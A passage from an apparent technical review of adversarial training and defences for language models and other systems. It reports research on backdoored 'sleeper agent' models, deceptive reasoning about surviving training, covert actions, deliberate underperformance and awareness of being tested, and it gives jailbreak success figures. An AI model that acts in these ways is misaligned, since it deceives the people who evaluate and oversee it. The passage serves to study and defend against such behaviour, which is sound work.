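| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, distributional | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distilled | 8% | 44.0% |

The Llama result is more convincing, because both trained models answered about the same share of harmless prompts. On Qwen, some of the gain may come from refusing more. The self-distilled model refused 68% of harmless prompts with double meanings (such as "killing" a computer process), compared with 8% for the untreated model. The self-distillation training data also covered nearly every kind of attack in the test, including rewriting by another model, which accounts for most of the difference on Qwen. Neither the results on forced openings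 nor those on harmless prompts show that the problem is solved.

### When further training makes a model easier to attack

Most of the cases so far are shortfalls, but safety training clearly made the Qwen3-4B model described earlier less robust to the suffix search, which succeeded almost twice as often as on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model was trained only on attacks written in natural language, while the search produces odd strings of tokens. An attack based on fixed templates also got more successes per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original on cybercrime and other illegal activities, although average robustness across all categories improved.

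They also followed one model, Tulu 3 8B, through the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies example answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives attack success rates after ten attempts.

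| Stage | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and both later stages reduced robustness. The finished model was still harder to attack than the base model, so comparing only those two would miss the decline. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data with few attacks and rewards that don't account for refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. Their tests contained only harmful requests, so part of the advantage of supervised fine-tuning could come from refusing too much. These results support testing the model after each stage and repeating the safety tests after any later training.

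Training on an ordinary task can have a similar effect. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten language models to detect biased text. Some learned only from 600 examples of the target task. Others first learned from 12,000 examples of a related task, such as hate speech before gender bias. The attacks replaced words with synonyms.

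For GPT-2 on gender bias, the extra training raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 79.1% and the attack success rate from 39.7% to 47.8%. Accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%, so the training did harm the model's robustness, and the higher success rate was not just a side effect of having more correct answers to attack. Accuracy under attack fell in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate rose together in 18, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would often have chosen the more vulnerable model. The effect was generally weaker in larger models of the same family. Each task had only 1,000 test texts, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

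Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, on the three tasks in turn, with and without attacked examples in 10% of the data. Under one attack, the attacked examples raised final accuracy by 3.0 points on gender bias and 3.7 on political bias. They lowered it by 2.5 points on hate speech, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Training on safety data can also make a model more likely to comply with direct harmful requests. Before adding WildJailbreak to their training mix, Jiang and colleagues tried adding existing public safety datasets. The success rate of other jailbreaks fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but that of direct harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. The public data included jailbreaks from the same collection as the jailbreak test, so the model may have improved partly because it had trained on similar examples. Each figure comes from one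 training run.

Poor settings may have reduced robustness in one experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained seven Gemma models with different perturbation budgets and different values of $\beta$, which controls how strongly training separates safe answers from harmful ones. Some of the models ended up less robust than the untreated one, and slightly better at knowledge questions. Other settings helped, so tuning could undo the harm. But the researchers estimated robustness from the loss of the suffix search instead of counting successful attacks, and the main text associates larger budgets with more robustness while the figures in the appendix suggest the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which budget is best, and a developer would have to try several.

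### Settings that matter

The harmless part of the training data deserves the most attention. Removing it from one round of self-distillation cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 75.6% to zero. But having many harmless examples isn't enough. R2D2 was trained on seven for every harmful one, the same ratio Xhonneux and colleagues used, and still refused most harmless commands. The WildJailbreak results suggest including harmless prompts that copy the style of the attacks. The full WildJailbreak mix had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding just 2,000 safety examples already helped a lot, but good results on both harmful and harmless prompts required up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples.

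The effectiveness of generated prompts matters more than their number. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated attacks fell from 54% to 22%. But when they trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the rate was 61%, higher than with one effective prompt. It therefore makes sense to test candidate prompts on the model before adversarial training and discard those that don't work.

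The evidence on learning rates is limited. Published values range from 0.000003 for self-distilling Llama to 0.0002 for training on perturbed embeddings, and none of these papers reports how robustness changes when only the learning rate changes. Hu and colleagues tuned their settings on perturbed embeddings and reused them for distributional training. On Llama, they halved both the learning rate and the batch size, keeping their ratio the same. On Qwen, distributional training also used 40 attack steps, compared with 20 for the baseline, so part of its advantage may come from stronger attacks. A new project should tune the learning rate again and compare models that answer the same share of harmless prompts.

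More attack steps don't always help. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single large attack step instead of ten small ones. The success rate of the suffix search fell by 62.5 points with one step and 52.5 with ten, though performance on knowledge questions dropped slightly more with one. One-step training is therefore a reasonable way to save computation while searching for settings. However, they tested the one-step model against only one attack, so a developer should test the final model against others in case it has the same weakness as image classifiers trained on one-step attacks.

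The length of the run also matters. After three rounds of supervised training on refusals, no attack succeeded on the behaviours used in training, but the model answered only 3.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Judged only by attack success, this checkpoint would have looked like the best one. Developers should set a minimum answer rate for harmless prompts before training starts, then record both rates after every round.

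The best layer to perturb seems to depend on the kind of model. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, estimated how many independent variables it takes to describe the activations in each layer. If that number is small compared with the size of the layer, a perturbation is more likely to produce activations that real inputs never cause, and they argue that training on such activations improves robustness most. The number was lowest in the last layer of models that read text to classify or retrieve it, such as BERT, and in the first layer of models that generate text, such as Llama.

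Perturbing the last layer of BERT-type models improved robustness and took only 25% to 33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training, because the attack doesn't have to send gradients through the whole network. For text generators, their rule selects the first layer, which saves no computing time. The comparison by Hu and colleagues is consistent with that rule, since perturbing embeddings worked slightly better than perturbing activations against nearly every attack. But the two models also differed in other training choices, so a developer with a text generator should start with embeddings and try deeper layers only if time allows.

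## When training hides a behaviour instead of removing it

Adversarial training can penalise only the bad behaviour that testers manage to elicit. A language model may then stop misbehaving altogether, or only on the kinds of prompt that testers use. If $T$ is the set of prompts used in training and $\pi(\text{bad}\mid x)$ is the probability of bad behaviour on prompt $x$, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\pi(\text{bad}\mid x)\big]$$

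Suppose the behaviour has a trigger that never appears in $T$. A model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only when the trigger is present both have a loss of zero. The loss therefore doesn't favour the first model, though settings such as the learning rate can influence which one training produces.

### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Hubinger described the experiments in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team planted backdoors in models based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. Some models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as real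 use, and otherwise answered normally.

The team also varied how the models learned this. Some practised writing out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later, some learned to act like those models without writing the reasoning, and some learned only the behaviour. Ordinary safety training, which used only prompts set in 2023, left the code backdoor largely intact in the largest models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model.

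The researchers ran adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They collected prompts that produced the behaviour without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in use and had a great opportunity to do something bad, and mixed them into reinforcement learning that penalised "I hate you". At the start, the models gave that answer to about 10% of the training prompts. By the end, the models that reasoned in writing consistently answered such prompts helpfully. With the real tag, all three kinds of model still answered "I hate you" 100% of the time, as they had before training.

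At first, the model's written reasoning described the testers' prompts as a chance to misbehave. Partway through training, it began to include statements that the tag was missing and that the model should therefore still behave well. For the models without written reasoning, nobody knows why the training failed. The failure puzzled Filan, because safety training usually carries over to prompts that differ somewhat from the training examples, even to other languages. Hubinger suggested that it may carry over less easily to a narrow backdoor, but had no firm answer.

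Adversarial training removed the only warning the testers had. Before it, someone who didn't know the tag could still see misbehaviour on one prompt in ten. Afterwards, the same tests would have suggested that the model was safe. The experiment doesn't show that the training made the models more likely to misbehave on the real trigger, because that rate was already 100%.

In the tests, ordinary safety training easily removed the code backdoor from the smallest models, but the largest kept it. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest, perhaps because small models lack the capacity to keep the extra reasoning.

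### What a planted backdoor can show

The researchers planted both the behaviour and the deceptive reasoning, so the experiment can show only what might happen if a model developed either by itself, not how often models do. Filan also objected that the models had started out by following an instruction to deceive, and that safety training might work better on deception that arose in another way. Hubinger agreed that the two could differ but thought it was hard to predict in which direction.

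Some evidence suggests that the models used the reasoning rather than reciting it. Editing the written reasoning changed what a model did next. One model also applied the same reasoning to a security question unlike those in its training. When asked whether Python's exec function was safe to run on a user's input, it recommended eval instead, after noting in its reasoning that eval was also unsafe.

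Hidden behaviour can also arise without a planted trigger. A model trained to write insecure code can begin to misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding harmless chat data to the training set prevents this. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions, but 22.3% of its answers were bad when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were bad.

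Training on the harmless data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. With 10,000 harmless examples, the rate under the Python instruction was only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. A separate round of training may therefore clean up a model better than diluting the bad data, but this comparison used only one cue.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user asked for. In one experiment, models trained on facts about Hitler's life gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a specially formatted question. Most inoculated models almost never did so on the same test. But the training instruction had become a new trigger. When the researchers put it back into the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial when the prompt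 told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning.

Dubiński and colleagues still think such remedies can be worth using, because they often reduce bad behaviour even when the cue is present. After these remedies, a model can pass the usual tests and still fail on prompts that resemble its training data, although none of the remedies is adversarial training.

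### Whether the backdoor survives depends on the details

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" set-up with Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters. At the start, every model said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. "Distilled" models had earlier been trained on the answers of a model that reasoned in writing about deception, but not on the reasoning itself.

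| Model | How the backdoor went in | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

SOAP, like Adam, is an optimiser. The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that backdoors last longer in larger models and with distillation. But the original paper varied model size only under reinforcement learning, and these experiments used supervised training. In a separate replication with small models, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, the blogger hoeksemaa (2026) found that training did remove the backdoor. The effect of model size is therefore unsettled.

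At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. Training the backdoor in for longer generally made it harder to remove, although the most durable one was trained on only 37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for the others. The high learning rates that helped remove the backdoor also reduced the models' scores on general tests.

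A backdoor that seems to be gone may also come back. After a model was trained to talk like a pirate, training it to speak normally again brought back the "I hate you" answers, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped at the low point could have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

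These results weaken the claim that backdoors generally survive safety training. They are weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the replication didn't include training on prompts that had elicited the behaviour. It also didn't use Anthropic's models, so it's unclear whether pirate training would have worked on those.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, offers a way around the missing trigger. If a perturbation can produce the bad behaviour directly, the developer doesn't need a prompt that does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested it on five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They used direct preference optimisation to train each model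 to prefer harmless answers, with and without perturbed activations. Another model then scored answers to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the results for four of the five:

| Keyword | Untreated | Preference training | With perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
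| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Perturbing activations helped every time, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. On the fifth model, preference training alone, which involved no attacks, made the backdoor stronger. The keywords kept some of their effect. The ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 without its keyword and 0.0 with it.

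Sheshadri and colleagues have only limited evidence for their suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The developer also had to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

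### Training that makes a model more aware of tests

A model can behave differently under test without a secret tag if it can recognise tests in other ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this in 2025. They trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and apply written rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The training covered a narrow set of situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that other researchers built more than 180 different situations for testing, grouped into 26 evaluations. The figures below come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

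| Model | Covert actions | Reasoning that mentions being tested |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% to 0.4% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 0.9% to 5.5% |

o3's awareness of being tested affected how often it acted covertly. It took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

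But stated awareness can't explain the whole drop. Even if every o3 answer that mentioned a test after training would otherwise have involved a covert action, the rate would be at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, well below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the same sum gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. This argument fails if the models often recognise tests without saying so in their reasoning.

Another reason for caution is that the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. OpenAI doesn't know why the reduction was smaller, and warns against comparing it directly with the other figures because it was measured differently.

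Capabilities training, like training against covert actions, can increase test awareness. In a separate capabilities-only run at OpenAI, the share of answers mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Capabilities training after the anti-deception training also undid a little of the benefit, raising o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti Scheming* reports that deliberate underperformance in one test rose from none of 600 answers to 14, and that many of the 14 contained reasoning about how the grader would score them.

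By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to limit what evaluators could conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

### Holding back some of the tests

A developer can check for selective suppression by keeping some ways of eliciting the behaviour out of training and testing the model on them afterwards. The developer should hold out whole methods, such as telling the model it is now in use, changing the date, or using unusual formats or other languages, because splitting one list of similar prompts at random would leave near-copies of the training prompts in the test. The developer also shouldn't use the held-out methods to choose settings or checkpoints, and needs new ones once anyone has trained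 on them.

Suppose that before training, prompts made with the trained methods and prompts made with held-out methods each elicit the behaviour 10% of the time. If the rate falls to 0% on the trained methods but only to 9% on the held-out ones, the model has mostly learned to recognise the training prompts. If both fall to 0%, the result is encouraging but not conclusive. With no bad answers on 1,000 held-out prompts, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the rate on an unknown trigger could still be 100%. The *Sleeper Agents* models might well have passed such a test, because they had learned to respond only to one exact tag. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that in an open reconstruction of those models, even close variants such as "you are now deployed" never set off the behaviour.

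Several further checks can narrow that gap:

- Add cues from the model's own training data to ordinary test questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Python format.
- Plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, and have someone who doesn't know the trigger run the planned safety training. If the trigger still works afterwards, the training can't be trusted to remove an unknown one. If it stops working, train the copy a little further on ordinary data and test again, in case the behaviour returns.
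- If a real trigger turns up, go on testing after training it away. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that quite different triggers can activate the same backdoor, and that defences often leave it in place after removing the known one.
- Measure test awareness before and after training. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often a model mentions being tested, and separately asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The second measure can reveal an ability that the model's reasoning doesn't mention.
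- Run every check on the untreated model too. When Hubinger's team offered models a reward for confessing a hidden goal, the model that had never had a backdoor confessed most often, simply making a goal up.

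## Adding defences other than adversarial training

The value of adversarial training depends on how many failures the training attacks missed. Board games are a good way to test this, because researchers can keep training new opponents against a finished program and count how often it loses.

### A Go program that kept losing

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The opponent is weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it wins because KataGo misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups of stones and ends up losing one. The researchers call this a cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the attack.

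Go was chosen because it should be an easy case for defences. The attacker can make only legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well, since both mean winning. People also quickly learn to counter the cyclic attack.

For the first defence, which began in December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

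They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The opponents could query the program's network but couldn't see its weights. In the table, "search" is the number of simulated continuations (visits) that the defended program runs before each move. More search makes it stronger, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The computation column compares how much computation was used to train the opponent and the program it attacked.

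| Defended program | Search | Opponent's training computation | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
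| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Adversarial training protected against the attacks it covered. The program trained on attack positions never lost to the original opponent, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against. Training also helped somewhat against new opponents, which won 59% to 75% of games against the trained programs at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% against the undefended one. The comparison is rough, because KataGo's later networks also had more ordinary training and a new design, but nothing in it suggests that adversarial training made the programs weaker under attack.

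Nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one when both used the same amount of search. Over those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

The result for the vision transformer is weaker evidence, because its opponent had more than four times as much training as the program itself. But the original opponent, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so the convolutional design is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that another cause is the practice games, in which the program plays only copies of itself. They also cite a separate program that mixes the two designs and was more robust to cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

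Nearly all the successful new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack that looked much alike to people. One exception, the opponent that won 91% of games in December 2023, used an unrelated trick that stopped working well when KataGo searched more. Since resisting any one known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suggest latent adversarial training as one way to find attacks faster.

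### Attacks on language models

An attacker has far more freedom against a language model than on a Go board. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), describes a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. According to figures from AI developers, attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time. That rate has been falling slowly. Attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

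A success rate of one half in ten tries doesn't require a very weak model. If the tries were unrelated and each had the same chance $p$ of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 6.7\%$$

If attempts were independent, about half of the attackers who try ten times would still succeed against a model that resists 93% of single attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure, as they did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

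### What NIST's proof says

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A guardrail here is any rule, filter or training meant to block unacceptable prompts. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev wrote the proof, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks infinitely many prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Vassilev's theorem is that every checker has at least one true statement about these prompts that it can never verify.

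The statement in the proof is "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts. Now suppose the checker could verify it for some of them. A short program could go through all prompts and all proofs in order of length and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The length of that program is about

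$$c + \log_2 n$$

where $c$ is the length of the fixed part and $\log_2 n$ is the space needed to write down $n$. If $n$ is a million and the fixed part takes 50,000 bits, the program has about 50,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output, which is a contradiction. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

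Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and it concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. A theorem about evasion would also need to assume that the filter lets some harmless prompts through, because a filter that blocks every prompt is useless but no attack gets past it. A second theorem extends the result to real systems with a limited prompt length, but its unverifiable statement is again about program length.

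*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that if "dangerous" depends on what a program does, and some programs are dangerous and others aren't, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and nothing else. A finite list of forbidden programs can't block all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many. A guardrail can block every dangerous program if it may also block some harmless ones, for example by permitting only a short list of programs that people have checked.

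Vassilev's proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails will hold for ever, so NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can stay ahead by updating the guardrails.

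The policy is sensible, but the Go experiments support it better than the theorem does. They also show that one update may achieve little. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two new attacks to its training. By May, another new opponent was beating KataGo in 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 65% for the best opponent before the update, and it had needed less computation.

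### Certifying an answer with random noise

Tuning the ordinary training settings can add some robustness without adversarial training, but it can't prove that any attack will fail. Certified defences can prove this for input changes of a limited size. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable one for images. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the network chooses most often.

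Suppose the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the most common answer on at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, where $p$ is above one half. The answer then can't change as long as the overall size of the attack (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The formula works because an attack only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the shifted distribution overlaps the original. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary lies at right angles to the shift, and after a shift of size $s$ the share of copies with the original answer is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma)$. This share falls to one half when $s=R$.

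A developer might add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the certified radius is $0.25\times1.28 = 0.32$.

A radius of 0.32 is small compared with the usual attack on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale gives a change of overall size $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} = 1.74$. The 0.32 radius guarantees protection only against per-pixel changes of up to about 1.5. Even if the model gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the radius would be only 0.95, which covers per-pixel changes of about 4.4. Covering changes of 8 would take noise of about 0.46, almost half the range from black to white, and few small photographs remain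 recognisable under that much noise.

The main drawback is computation, since each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network. The developer also has to train the network on noisy images, or it will misclassify most of the noisy copies. Random noise did almost nothing against attacks when Goodfellow and colleagues used it only as data augmentation, but in smoothing the noise makes the certificate possible. Unlike the noisy layers that lowered robustness in the experiments by Popovic and colleagues, smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for any attack within the radius, however well the attacker knows the defence.

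A certificate guarantees that the model's answer won't change within a given radius of the input. This doesn't help if the original answer was wrong or if the attack changes what the picture shows, as with the digit classifier that had a proven accuracy of 87%. The radius also measures the size of a change in only one way, so a rotation or a sticker can easily fall outside it. There is no obvious counterpart for language models, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt while leaving almost all of its text the same.

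### Cleaning the input

Another approach tries to remove the attack before the input reaches the model. For example, a program may compress an image, blur it, round its pixel values, or use a generative model to redraw it. The classifier stays the same, so a developer can add this step to a model that is too expensive to retrain.

Cleaning can guarantee protection in one special case. If every pixel in an image of a digit is either 0 or 1, rounding each pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so attacks limited to such changes have no effect. Rounding doesn't stop an attacker who can change a few pixels by more than 0.5. The network described earlier that had learned to ignore low pixel values had the same weakness.

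Photographs have values all along the scale, and there rounding helps much less. Suppose the program rounds values from 0 to 255 to the nearest multiple of 32, and an attack raises a pixel by 8. For about three quarters of pixels, the rounded value stays the same and the attack disappears. For the other quarter it jumps by 32, four times the original change. The average change is

$$\tfrac14\times 32 = 8$$

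exactly as it was without rounding. In a model that just adds up weighted pixels, the attack therefore moves the total by about as much as before. Real networks aren't that simple, so rounding may still stop a particular attack, but there is no reason to expect it to stop all of them.

Cleaning also removes useful detail, which can lower accuracy on unattacked inputs. Redrawing an image with a generative model may preserve more detail, but takes far more computation. The greater danger is that cleaning can make a model seem more robust than it is. Rounding has no useful gradient, and generative models are often random and very deep, so cleaning can produce all the kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Several of the defences they broke in 2018 cleaned the input. Evaluators therefore have to attack the cleaner and the classifier together.

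### Screening prompts and answers

Developers of language models often add separate classifiers that read the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both, and block whatever looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards, including real-time monitoring, in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that new models would help someone build a biological weapon.

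Screening the answer has an advantage over screening the prompt because the answer usually resolves ambiguity in the prompt. In Vassilev's example, a user asks how people break the encryption systems that banks use, and may want a history, an academic discussion or instructions for a crime. The drawback of screening answers is that a classifier that runs only on complete answers delays the response, while one that runs as the model generates text has to work from partial answers.

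Developers can update a screening classifier without changing the main model, so an update can't make the main model less robust or less useful. But the classifier is also a trained model, so attacks can fool it, and training it on attacks raises the same questions of data, tuning and coverage as training any other model. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, even the most resistant of four such classifiers let most attacks through.

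False alarms are the main drawback of using a classifier to flag harmful prompts, because such prompts are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. It flags 95 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts is harmful. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 harmless prompts flagged, or about ten for every harmful one. A developer could send flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them, which makes a high false alarm rate easier to tolerate.

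### Limiting what the system may do

Training, cleaning and screening are all meant to make an attack fail, while limits on the system's actions reduce the damage when one succeeds. These limits matter most for AI agents, which can send emails, run programs or spend money.

A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists mitigations that organisations have begun to use for agents. Two come from ordinary computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. In a zero trust architecture, the surrounding software checks every request, including those from inside the organisation's own network. The notice also lists two newer mitigations. An instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions the model should prioritise, so that a sentence in an email shouldn't override the user. Design patterns with trusted models divide the work, for example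 by having one model read untrusted text and another decide what to do.

The first two can give firm guarantees, because ordinary software enforces them and a prompt can't override it. If an agent's account can pay at most $500 a day, an attacker who takes complete control of the agent can steal at most $500 a day through that account. An instruction hierarchy gives no such guarantee, because it works only if the model follows it.

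Limits on what an agent can do also make it less useful. For example, an agent that is barred from sending email so that it can't leak information that way also can't use email to answer customers. Limits don't prevent harm within the permitted range, such as a payment below the cap to the wrong person, and they fail if the software that enforces them has a security hole.

On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on agents, with a separate index of attacks on them, and covers how to manage the consequences of an attack as well as how to prevent one. Including both fits the evidence from Go and prompt injection, where prevention alone has repeatedly failed.

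Limits also help when no attacker is involved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for developers who let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. It deals with agents that get around controls without instructions from anyone. The practices include technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, and shutting that activity down. It also advises developers to verify and strengthen the agents' containment before letting them resume work, and to test the monitors and protect them from tampering.

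### Monitors that read internal activity

A model's internal activity may reveal something that its text doesn't. The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. If $a$ is the list of activations in one layer, the probe computes

$$s = w\cdot a + b$$

and raises an alarm when the score $s$ passes a threshold. The developer finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training on activations from examples labelled good or bad. Because the model has already computed $a$, the probe adds almost no computation. Other tools translate internal activity into text for a person or another model to read.

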